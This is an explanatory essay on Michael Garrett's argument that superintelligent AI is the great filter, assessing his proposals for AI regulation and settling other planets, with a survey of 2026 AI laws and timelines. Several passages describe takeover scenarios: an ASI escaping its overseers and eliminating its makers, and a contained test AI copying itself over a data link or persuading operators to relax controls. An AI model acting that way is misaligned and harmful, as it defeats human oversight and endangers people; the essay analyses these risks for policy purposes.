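# Michael Garrett's proposals for surviving superintelligent AI: regulation and settlement of other planets

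## The argument behind Garrett's two proposals

Michael Garrett is a radio astronomer who holds the Sir Bernard Lovell Chair of Astrophysics at the University of Manchester and formerly directed its Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics. He is active in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In 2024 he drew on that field to warn about artificial intelligence and to propose that humanity regulate it quickly and settle other planets.

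Garrett's warning starts from what astronomers call the Great Silence. For some sixty years they have looked for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as radio signals, laser pulses or the waste heat of enormous structures, and they have found none. This is puzzling because the Galaxy is old and full of planets, so other civilisations have had ample time to appear and spread.

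Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, gave the puzzle its best-known form. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a wave of colonisation visible across space, and placed present-day humanity at the eighth. Nobody has visibly completed the ninth, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this barrier the great filter. It may lie in humanity's past, at the origin of life or of complex cells, or in its future. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, concluded that finding fossils on Mars would be very bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and the filter is still ahead.

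### From superintelligence to a lifespan of two centuries

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, places the great filter ahead of us, at the development of AI. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and that each develops AI early on and then artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses its makers' intelligence. The danger begins before ASI, when rival groups turn AI into weapons. The speed of machine decisions escalates a conflict beyond anyone's intentions, and nuclear war may follow. A civilisation that survives this stage then faces ASI, which no longer depends on biological creatures and has little reason to spend energy and space on them. Garrett suggests it might remove them with an engineered virus, for example. He thinks merging with machines would not give ASI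 a reason to keep its makers, because bodies are fragile and take a lot of resources to maintain.

Garrett argues that a civilisation spread over several planets would be safer, because if disaster struck one planet, the others could survive and learn from it. They could also test new AI in isolation. But settlement takes too long. AI depends mostly on computation and data, while space travel is limited by energy and materials. ASI may therefore be a few decades away, and a self-sustaining settlement (one that could survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth) many decades or even centuries away. Garrett supposes that the same lag holds everywhere. Nearly every civilisation would then collapse after developing ASI but before establishing a self-sustaining settlement, and its longevity, L, the number of years for which it can communicate by radio, would be about 100–200 years.

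L is the last term of the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy communicating by radio at any one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the rate at which stars form, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of planets per system that could support life. Astronomers know these fairly well, and Garrett sets their product at 0.1 a year. The next three terms are the fractions of such planets on which life appears, intelligence follows, and an advanced technical civilisation develops. He sets their product at 0.1 too, the value that optimistic astronomers use. So N is about 0.1 × 0.1 × L, or 0.01 L, and a lifespan of 100–200 years gives one or two civilisations at a time, including humanity.

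Garrett's calculation assumes the figure of 100–200 years. He bases it on Earth's timetable, a sample of one, and then checks that the resulting N is consistent with the failure to detect any other civilisation. In an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, he gave a shorter figure of under 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans could first send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, when he expects ASI. Eighty years would make N about 0.8, which is fewer than the "handful" of civilisations he mentions in that article.

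Garrett's recommendations also differ between his two texts. In the abstract of his paper, he proposes quickly establishing regulatory frameworks for AI, including international measures, and advancing a multiplanetary society. In the conclusion, he presses only for regulation, which he wants to be strict and global, although in the preceding pages he calls effective regulation very difficult and perhaps impossible. In his article in The Conversation, he again makes both proposals, calling for robust regulatory frameworks that explicitly include military systems and for more resources to make humanity multiplanetary as soon as possible.

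### How much the silence can support

The silence is consistent with a very long L as well as a short one, because searches could easily miss civilisations that exist. Garrett grants in his paper that large radio telescopes, which see only a small patch of sky at once, have a minimal chance of detecting one of a handful of civilisations. A search with a real prospect of success would need to cover almost the whole sky.

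A rough calculation shows how little the surveys Garrett cites can rule out. If L were 10,000 years, N would be 100, or one civilisation per billion stars in a Galaxy of roughly 100 billion. One of the surveys observed 1,327 nearby stars. Even if it could have detected any transmitter among them, the chance that there was one is only slightly more than one in a million. On the same assumptions, L would have to exceed seven billion years before astronomers should have expected the survey to find one. Even with a sample a hundred times larger, L would have to exceed about 75 million years.

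The biological terms cause a different problem. Garrett notes that biologists favour values many orders of magnitude below 0.1. Take one in a billion, purely as an illustration:

| Longevity L | N if the biological terms come to 0.1 | N if they come to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 0.00000002 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

In the right-hand column, the Galaxy is silent whatever AI does to civilisations. The silence can also be explained without siding with the biologists. Anders Sandberg, explaining *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper he wrote with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, objects to putting single guesses into the equation. Using ranges as wide as the actual scientific uncertainty gives a spread of possible numbers of civilisations in which an empty sky is unsurprising.

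The absence of colonisation is better evidence than the absence of radio signals. Bostrom reckons that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years. Only one civilisation would have to send them, and none appears to have done so. On Garrett's optimistic values, a new technical civilisation arises every hundred years, which makes a hundred million of them over ten billion years. For a filter that lies ahead to be plausible, Bostrom says it must destroy virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations. If it had only a good chance of destroying each one, some would survive.

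### What a filter ahead would imply for the remedies

A hundred million earlier civilizations would also be a problem for Garrett's proposals. Humans would hardly be the first to notice that AI is dangerous, to write rules for it, or to think of a neighbouring planet as a refuge. If nearly all of those civilizations died out anyway, these remedies nearly always fail or come too late. Bostrom accepts that if the filter is ahead, humanity has no reason to expect better luck than other species at its stage.

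Carl Shulman stated the argument precisely in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He uses the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to find him. If almost no civilisation escapes the filter, then almost none adopts a strategy that works, so humanity's adoption of a strategy is strong evidence that the strategy fails. The exception would be a strategy that hardly any other civilisation could have adopted, and Shulman does not consider awareness of the filter to be that rare.

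This is a bigger problem for settlement than for regulation. A filter ahead of us is, by definition, whatever keeps civilisations from spreading through space, so a plan to get past it by spreading through space assumes much of what needs to be shown. A foothold on Mars is far short of colonising the Galaxy, and the filter could lie somewhere between the two, but in that case a foothold did not save the civilisations that had one.

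None of this makes the proposals pointless. Hanson thought that knowing of a filter ahead might help humanity improve its chances, and he suggested giving much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat in Arizona, which might let some people survive a disaster. Shulman also accepts that a strategy can improve the odds and still leave them poor. His argument is much more about how much to hope for than about whether to try. Garrett could also answer that other civilisations perished because they didn't regulate in time, as he thinks all technical civilisations probably misjudge the effects of AI badly. But he would then have to explain why humanity would misjudge them less.

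### A victorious ASI ought to be visible

Another difficulty is that an ASI that killed its makers would not necessarily stop producing detectable signals. Garrett writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the Galaxy despite the long journeys. Such an ASI should therefore be easier to detect than the species it replaced.

According to an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Katja Grace first raised this objection in 2010, and even Bostrom overlooked it when he listed superintelligence among the possible filters. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), Gregory Lewis argued that humans have neither observed a hostile alien AI nor fallen victim to one, so civilisations wiped out by their own AI cannot make up the main part of the filter. Miller, in *When two existential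 risks are better than one* (2018), treated the great filter and hostile AI as anti-correlated risks, so that humanity is in danger from at most one of them. Paul Gilster raised the objection against Garrett's paper in *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024). He wrote that a window of 100–200 years may suit biological civilisations, but that the activities of their machine successors should show up in the search for technosignatures.

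Garrett has an answer to part of this. In The Conversation he describes states that hand power to competing autonomous systems, which then fight a war that destroys the whole civilisation, including the AI, so nothing is left to expand. But as Bostrom points out, a collapse that sets a civilisation back by a few thousand years explains nothing on the timescale of the Galaxy, since the survivors can start again. For Garrett's answer to work, all but a handful of those hundred million civilisations would have to fight a war that left neither people who could rebuild nor machines that could repair themselves, and fight it before any ASI got off the planet. The AI systems fighting that war may also fall well short of ASI. This explanation therefore doesn't depend on ASI, the stage Garrett fears most, and the part of his programme it supports is the regulation of military AI.

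In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, gives reasons to doubt that all ASIs would stay at home if they won. He considers the point at which a civilisation can use AI to run, repair and extend industry beyond its home planet with little biological help. After that point, expansion takes little energy and, compared with the age of the Galaxy, little time. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and would cross the Galaxy in some ten million years, about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

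Ivliev argues that sending backups to other stars is rational if pV > c, where p is the probability that a catastrophe in one place ends the civilisation, V is the value it sets on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes. This is only a sketch, because V and c need a common unit and a backup may not remove all of the risk. But c is so small that these details hardly matter, and Ivliev needs only some civilisations to accept the reasoning. He infers that no civilisation within reach of the Solar System got far enough to send probes. He therefore places the filter one step later than Garrett does, before self-extending industry in space.

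He also expects such expansion to be quiet, relying on archives and small dormant probes and giving off little waste heat. This weakens the objection from visibility, because an empty-looking sky is then poorer evidence that no victorious ASI exists. Ivliev thinks it simpler to suppose that none has come near, since many independent civilisations would all have to show improbable restraint to stay hidden. Astronomers could test this by searching the Moon and the asteroids for small artefacts, but they have done little such searching.

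### Garrett's later explanation

Garrett has since offered an account of the silence in which nobody has to die. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces the lifespan of a civilisation with a detection window, τ, the period during which its technology is of a kind that present instruments can pick up. Its technical level K grows exponentially at a rate α. Below a level Kmin its signals are too weak to notice across interstellar distances, and above Kmax it uses means that humans cannot yet detect. The time it takes to pass from one level to the other is

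τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

where α is ln 2 divided by the time in which technology doubles. Garrett guesses that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. A millionfold is roughly twenty doublings, so the window lasts about twenty doubling times: 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 500 years if it doubles every 25 years, and 100 years if it doubles every five, which he considers a reasonable figure for growth driven by AI. For a machine civilisation that doubles its technology every year the window is some 20 years.

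He then replaces L in the Drake equation with τ. A window of 100–200 years gives one or two detectable civilisations, as it did in 2024, but the window is now how long a civilisation stays detectable, and the civilisation may exist long afterwards. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with rarity and self-destruction.

The model's inputs are uncertain. The doubling times for slower growth go back to Buckminster Fuller's estimate of how fast human knowledge grows, and the millionfold improvement is a guess, although the result depends on it only weakly. Garrett acknowledges that growth may stall, that old beacons may keep transmitting for millennia, and that an advanced AI might build stronger radio beacons instead of giving them up. The model also explains the absence of radio signals better than the absence of megastructures, which Garrett says could last for millions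 of years.

In the University of Manchester's March 2026 interview *Science or just fiction*, Garrett's preferred explanation is that much older civilisations exist, thousands or even millions of years old, but human "stone age technology" cannot detect them. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that nearly all civilisations end within two centuries. It does not guarantee safety for the civilisations' makers, however, since the long-lived civilisations in Garrett's 2025 paper may well be machines that outlasted the creatures who built them. The paper ends with the question of whether human intelligence will still be around to see the search succeed.

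### The case without the silence

If the Great Silence is compatible with short-lived civilisations, long-lived civilisations, rare life and quiet machines, it can neither support nor refute the two proposals. An ASI that killed humanity and then filled the Galaxy would not explain the silence, but it would still be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. And if technical civilisations are rare enough, the sky would look empty even if every one of them ended that way.

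Most of Garrett's reasons for regulation do not depend on other civilisations. He argues that states compete for military advantage, that people hand decisions to systems that act faster than they do, and that an AI able to redesign itself could advance too quickly for its overseers to control. These claims can be assessed using evidence from Earth. Without the SETI premise, the case for regulation loses the suggestion that nearly every civilisation before us has failed. The deadline stays the same because Garrett took it from forecasts of ASI, and it is only as reliable as those forecasts.

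The main argument for settlement also holds, because an asteroid or a war could destroy a species confined to one planet. The argument is weaker when applied to ASI. It assumes that a disaster on one planet would not spread to the others, but Garrett also holds that machines are better suited to crossing space than their makers, so an ASI could reach the other planets too.

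## Regulating AI, including its military uses

Garrett's paper describes two ways AI could end a civilisation, and a rule that prevents one may have no effect on the other.

One danger is military escalation, in which rival states' AI systems act so fast that a clash becomes a nuclear war. Fast systems, officers who rely on them and nuclear weapons are enough to cause this without superintelligence, and all three already exist. The other danger is takeover, in which a superintelligent AI escapes its overseers' control and eliminates its makers, whether or not any states are at war.

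Rules against escalation need fewer parties to agree than rules against takeover. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an agreement among a few of them could greatly reduce the danger of escalation. But a single escaped ASI could take over, so rules against takeover have to reach everyone who could build one, including companies. The rules would also differ in content. Governments would limit what they delegate to machines to prevent escalation, but to prevent takeover they would have to limit how capable AI becomes or make developers show beforehand that people can control it.

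In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes a third route to disaster that connects these two. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He sees four ways a race to build AI that outperforms people could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to race, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. A state that expects its rival to win has a reason to attack first, perhaps by sabotaging training runs or chip factories. People would start this war deliberately, out of fear of what the other side was building, so keeping humans in charge of weapons would not prevent it. A limit on ASI that both sides trusted might.

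### Why Garrett singles out military systems

Garrett's main reason for concern about military AI is speed. In The Conversation he argues that people willingly hand power to machines that work faster and better without them. In war the slower side may lose, so each side is tempted to take people out of its systems to make them faster. The same advantage makes governments reluctant to regulate military AI. Unlike most rules for civilian AI, which restrict companies, a rule for military AI restricts the government that makes it.

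Garrett writes that the war in Gaza has devastatingly demonstrated this strategic advantage, but he names no system. A month earlier, the journalist Yuval Abraham had reported in *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024) that the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources told him officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine targets independently.

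If Abraham's sources are right, a person still approved each attack, so Lavender was not a lethal autonomous weapons system, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. It would illustrate a subtler problem, in which a person stays in the process but contributes very little. Aguirre expects that a commander whose AI repeatedly gives good advice will likewise end up doing little more than clicking to approve. Gaza is a poor example of the escalation Garrett fears, however, because Hamas had no comparable systems and the two sides' machines were not reacting to each other.

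Robin Geiss, director of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has more recently described risks closer to that fear. In Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026), he warned that AI is shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it, at the expense of human judgement, including in the nuclear domain. In ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), he said that AI is gradually entering early warning, intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, which makes it hard to say at what point people lose control.

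### Can something "impossible" be the remedy?

Garrett acknowledges that regulating AI will be difficult. Countries have different cultures, economies and priorities, so they will struggle to agree on a global framework. Some governments would be tempted to bend any rules they did agree on. AI would probably advance faster than the rules. Researchers in almost every field work on it, which makes oversight difficult. Even if every country complied, rogue organisations would be hard to control, and Garrett thinks autonomous weapons will inevitably spread to rogue nations or covert groups.

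Garrett concludes that regulation will be very difficult, "if not impossible to achieve". In the paper's next section, he writes that the continued presence of consciousness in the universe may depend on strict global regulation. If both statements are literally true, humanity has little hope, because he also expects settlement of other planets to come too late, and there is no obvious way to gain time for it without regulation. The statements are easier to reconcile if only watertight regulation is impossible and weaker regulation would still help.

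A made-up example shows how much it might help. Suppose that ten developers can each build an ASI, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses control is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

Now suppose that regulation cuts the risk to 1 per cent for nine developers, while the tenth ignores it. The chance becomes

1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent

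So imperfect regulation removes most of the danger in this example, and the one holdout accounts for about half of what remains. The real result could be worse, since the holdout might gain an advantage while the others are being careful. Still, the obstacles Garrett describes are much better reasons to expect imperfect regulation than to give up on it. His estimate that civilisations last 100–200 years doesn't change this, because it gives no information about how well partial regulation works.

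### What a detailed proposal would include

Garrett does not specify a treaty, threshold, inspector or penalty. That is understandable in an astronomy paper, but it makes the obstacles he describes hard to assess, because some become less serious once a proposal is specific. Others have tried to supply the detail. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced by limiting computation. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his longer essay, Aguirre (2025) explains how such limits could work in practice.

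Aguirre argues that governments should prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, using precise definitions and practical ways to verify compliance, while managing the powerful general systems that already exist, which involve many grey areas and need strong institutions. The prohibition has to be international, since a developer could otherwise move to another country. Each state could enforce the agreed rules on its own territory, as states do under many treaties, so no world authority is needed.

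Aguirre's threshold is an amount of computation. The only known way to make powerful general AI is to run enormous computations on specialised chips, which are scarce, expensive and very hard to manufacture. Software can cross a border in seconds, but authorities can count chips, which Aguirre compares to enriched uranium. In an example of how the scheme might work, he limits training a model to 10²⁷ operations and running it to 10²⁰ operations per second.

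Much of the inspection would happen inside the chips. Phones already have hardware that accepts only approved software and makes a stolen device useless. Aguirre wants AI chips with similar features:

- A chip would have a known location, and could behave differently or shut down depending on where it was.
- It would connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
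- It would perform only a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission, so a regulator could switch a model off by withholding that permission.
- It could also run a model no faster than a set speed.

For the most dangerous systems, Aguirre would add strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if nobody can prove negligence.

This would answer several of Garrett's objections. It matters less that researchers are scattered around the world if only a few organisations can assemble enough chips. Those organisations would also find it harder to cheat, and a rogue group would struggle to buy a large data centre unnoticed. Rules would still lag behind the technology. As algorithms improve, the same ability takes less computation, so a fixed limit grows weaker every year and regulators would have to keep lowering it. They would also need another way to check chips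 already in use that lack these features.

Aguirre has no technical answer to the conflict between national priorities. He grants that no participant in the AI race can risk stopping while the others continue. He hopes governments will come to see the race as suicidal, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to see nuclear war late in the Cold War. He thinks this will take either intense public advocacy or a serious disaster caused by AI.

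Limits on computation would also do little about escalation. The software that guides an autonomous drone can run on a small chip, using far less computation than any limit meant for ASI would allow. For the largest military systems, governments would be licensing their own armed forces. Aguirre's scheme mainly addresses takeover and the war that a race towards ASI might provoke.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

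Governments have adopted nothing close to Aguirre's scheme. The table lists the main measures and the danger that each could reduce, even if only slightly.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Whom it covers | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, with most duties on the large ones | Takeover |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Such developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Takeover |
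| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, from the start of 2027 | Large developers of such models | Takeover |
| European Union's AI Act | Yes | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Takeover |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | Mainly public authorities in those states | Neither directly |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Six countries and ten companies | Takeover |
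| UN Secretary-General's global framework | Not yet written | All countries, if they agree | Takeover, perhaps escalation |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules yet | States in the weapons convention | Escalation |
| Pledges on nuclear weapons, 2022 and 2024 | No | The US, Britain and France; the US and China | Escalation |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | No | The US and China | Escalation |

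The three American state laws avoid the problem of scattered research by regulating the few companies that can afford to train the largest models. California requires these companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require such reports within 72 hours and fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

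California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which is how the takeover Garrett describes would begin. But a company could publish its framework, report its incidents, pass its audits and still build an ASI. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is also no more than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's annual revenue. Aguirre considers the EU's AI Act significant but unable to directly prevent a company from developing or releasing a dangerous system, especially in the United States.

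International measures are weaker still. The signatories of the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is close to what Garrett wants, but so far it is only a request.

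At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open what CBS News calls an AI safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, because both governments treat AI as central to their economic and military rivalry. The same article gives some evidence that AI companies can slow down unilaterally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown that month, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development. However, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and a slowdown that lasts only while a company feels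 safely in the lead cannot replace regulation.

### The military exemption

Garrett wants regulation to cover military systems explicitly, but the main AI laws exclude them. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI, excludes national defence. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Governments have regulated companies but largely exempted their own armed forces, as one would expect from Garrett's account of their incentives.

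States have discussed autonomous weapons in separate talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want.

Most governments want some regulation of autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states favoured binding rules halfway through the convention's review conference in November. Guterres urged the delegates, who came from more than 120 states, to move towards negotiating a binding agreement with clear prohibitions and restrictions, Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to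 Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

The UN conference ended on 21 November with only an agreement to hold two more years of talks, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the US and Russia weakened the text, which leaves open whether any future measures will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By 2028 the discussions will have lasted fourteen years. Meanwhile, Deen describes armies already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Lebanon and elsewhere. These events are strong evidence for two of Garrett's obstacles, conflicting national interests and rules that lag behind the technology. They provide little evidence about cheating, because there is no agreement on these weapons to break yet.

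Cheating would be a serious problem if there were an agreement. A software update can turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that chooses its own targets, so an inspector who examines the aircraft may not see the difference. Geiss says armed groups already use AI to plan, carry out and supply their operations, and UNIDIR has started work on that risk. UNIDIR is also writing guidelines for the defence industry, but they will be voluntary.

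Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would address only part of the risk of nuclear war. Garrett also sees danger in AI systems that advise commanders but may never fire a weapon themselves.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

States have made more progress on the last step, the decision to launch. In 2022 the US, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Both are political statements that no court or inspector can enforce, and Russia was not a party to either. The 2022 pledge is more useful against escalation because it also covers the information that reaches a leader. The wording of the 2024 statement would still allow a president to order a launch because of a faulty AI warning.

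Trump and Xi went further in one respect when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would cover conventional war, where escalation would probably start. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. He referred to "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The understanding he described sets no limit on developing ASI.

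Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The word "major" leaves room for smaller automated clashes, which could grow into larger ones before a human has to approve anything. "Involvement" could mean a careful decision or 20 seconds spent confirming a machine's recommendation. For the agreement to help prevent escalation, the governments would have to define both words and find a way to check each other's compliance without exposing their command systems.

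## Settling other planets before superintelligence arrives

Garrett's other proposal, settling other planets, would matter most if regulation failed. He expects that if AI destroyed one world, people on others would survive and could learn from its failure. He also expects separate settlements to provide isolated places to test advanced AI.

How much the survivors could learn would depend on how the disaster happened. If engineers on Earth struggled for years to control an AI and reported on their efforts, people on Mars would have a detailed record to study. They would have very little if Earth stopped transmitting within a week, and they could not trust any later messages, because an ASI might have written them. They would also need to be able to act on what they learned. A settlement that used the same AI as Earth would have to replace it quickly, perhaps while depending on it for air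 and water.

### Testing AI on another world

Distance protects well against some of the dangers of a test. An engineered virus on Mars would need a spacecraft and several months to reach Earth. But data travels at the speed of light, so a radio signal from Mars takes only about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. An AI consists of data, and a copy of it could leave Mars the same way. If the model takes up one terabyte and the link carries 25 megabits a second, sending the copy would take

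8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (25 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 320,000 seconds

or just under four days.

Isolation therefore depends mainly on controlling the link. The operators would have to keep the AI away from spacecraft and from any transmitter that could carry a copy of it. They would also have to limit what comes back to short reports that people check. Even a short report could contain harmful code or an argument that persuades readers to relax the controls. Cutting the link completely would remove that danger, but nobody on Earth would learn the results.

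Laboratories on Earth can already isolate an AI by running it on computers with no outside connection. Moving it to another planet adds protection against physical escape, at enormous cost. That protection is smaller if a company trains the model on Earth and then ships it to Mars, because the dangerous system will already have existed on Earth. To avoid this, the company would have to train the model on Mars, which would take a large data centre and a power station.

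Such a site would not need settlers. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, the space scientist Philip Metzger (2016) describes mines and factories on the Moon that people operate remotely from Earth, with a round-trip signal delay of 2.7 seconds or less. He thinks astronauts would make the work faster and easier but are not required. Something similar could work for a data centre, although remote control also needs a communications link. Anyone living nearby could be the first victim of a failed test, so testing AI inside a settlement would endanger the people Garrett hopes will survive. The best site is therefore one where nobody lives.

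A developer racing against rivals would also have little reason to wait for an off-world test unless a rule forced every developer to wait. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is planning for AI in space that is closely connected to Earth. Zimmerman (2026), in *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*, reports that the company has applied to launch 100,000 satellites, partly to supply computing power to AI devices on Earth and the Moon.

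### When a settlement could survive alone

People on another world are a safeguard against the loss of Earth only if they can live without it. An outpost relies on supplies from Earth, and if those stopped, its crew would live only until they ran out of something they could not make. The International Space Station, for example, has had people aboard since 2000 and still depends on supply ships.

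Engineers describe this dependence in terms of closure, the share of a new factory's mass that existing factories can produce locally. Metzger cites a 1980 study that called for 100 tons of equipment on the Moon to reach 80 per cent closure, so a fifth of each new factory's mass would still come from Earth. Even 99 per cent would not be enough if the last 1 per cent included computer chips or airlock seals, because a self-sustaining settlement has to make everything it needs to survive, including the machines that make its other machines.

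A settlement also needs enough people to raise children and replace every specialist who dies. Nobody knows whether humans can have healthy children in Martian gravity, which is 38 per cent of Earth's. Garrett lists biomedical and behavioural problems among the unsolved difficulties, along with how to govern several planets.

Published estimates of the number of people needed vary enormously. Musk, in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), which Garrett cites, put it at a million. At 100 people per ship, that would take 10,000 flights. Earth and Mars are well placed for the journey only about every 26 months, and Musk expected the city to need 20 to 50 of these opportunities, or 40 to 100 years from the first ship. He has since estimated that the city would need about a million tonnes of cargo. Garrett says settlement may take many decades, also citing Florian Neukart's *Towards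 Sustainable Horizons*, a blueprint for colonising Mars.

Jean-Marc Salotti reached a far lower figure in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020). He compared the hours of work survival would require with the hours settlers would have, and concluded that 110 people could be enough. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in a 2010 blog post that maintaining today's technology takes between 100 million and a billion people. Moving even 100 million people at 100 per ship would take a million flights. Garrett also cites a book by Sylvia Ekström, Javier Nombela and Michel Mayor whose French title means "We will not live on Mars, or anywhere else".

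Much of the disagreement is about how much technology the settlers would have to maintain. On Earth a small group can fall back on simple farming, but on Mars people would die without working machines. That favours the higher estimates, unless robots can do most of the work.

Metzger thinks they can. His robots would start with easy products, such as water and crude metal, and gradually move on to the parts they had been importing. In his team's model, landing 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over a few decades produces 150 tons of factory hardware, and landing 42 tons produces up to 100,000 tons. He expects the project to take two to four decades and to cost, with a crewed outpost included, less than 30 per cent of the civil space budgets of the space station's partners. But he calls the modelling simplistic, and it covers a self-sufficient industry without a population that could live off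 it indefinitely.

### Why AI moves faster

Garrett expects ASI to arrive well before a self-sustaining settlement because computation improves faster than anything limited by energy and materials. Developers can copy a better program almost for free and use it to help write the next one, but engineers who build habitats have to wait to find out whether people stay healthy in them.

Good opportunities to fly to Mars come 26 months apart, so an engineer whose lander crashed would have to wait for the next one to try again. Recent measurements suggest that AI could improve greatly in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates AI's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On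 METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, it would double about seven times in 26 months, a roughly 150-fold increase.

Garrett overstates the contrast between AI and space travel when he writes that AI can in theory improve itself almost without physical constraints. Training needs chips and electricity, and companies have to build factories and power stations to supply them. These limits could slow AI down, although companies can expand a data centre without waiting for a launch window, as missions to other planets must.

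### The AI timetable in late 2026

In The Conversation, Garrett gave 2040 as the date for ASI. Progress since he wrote suggests that it could come much sooner. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would fall just short of ASI, which would have to far surpass people.

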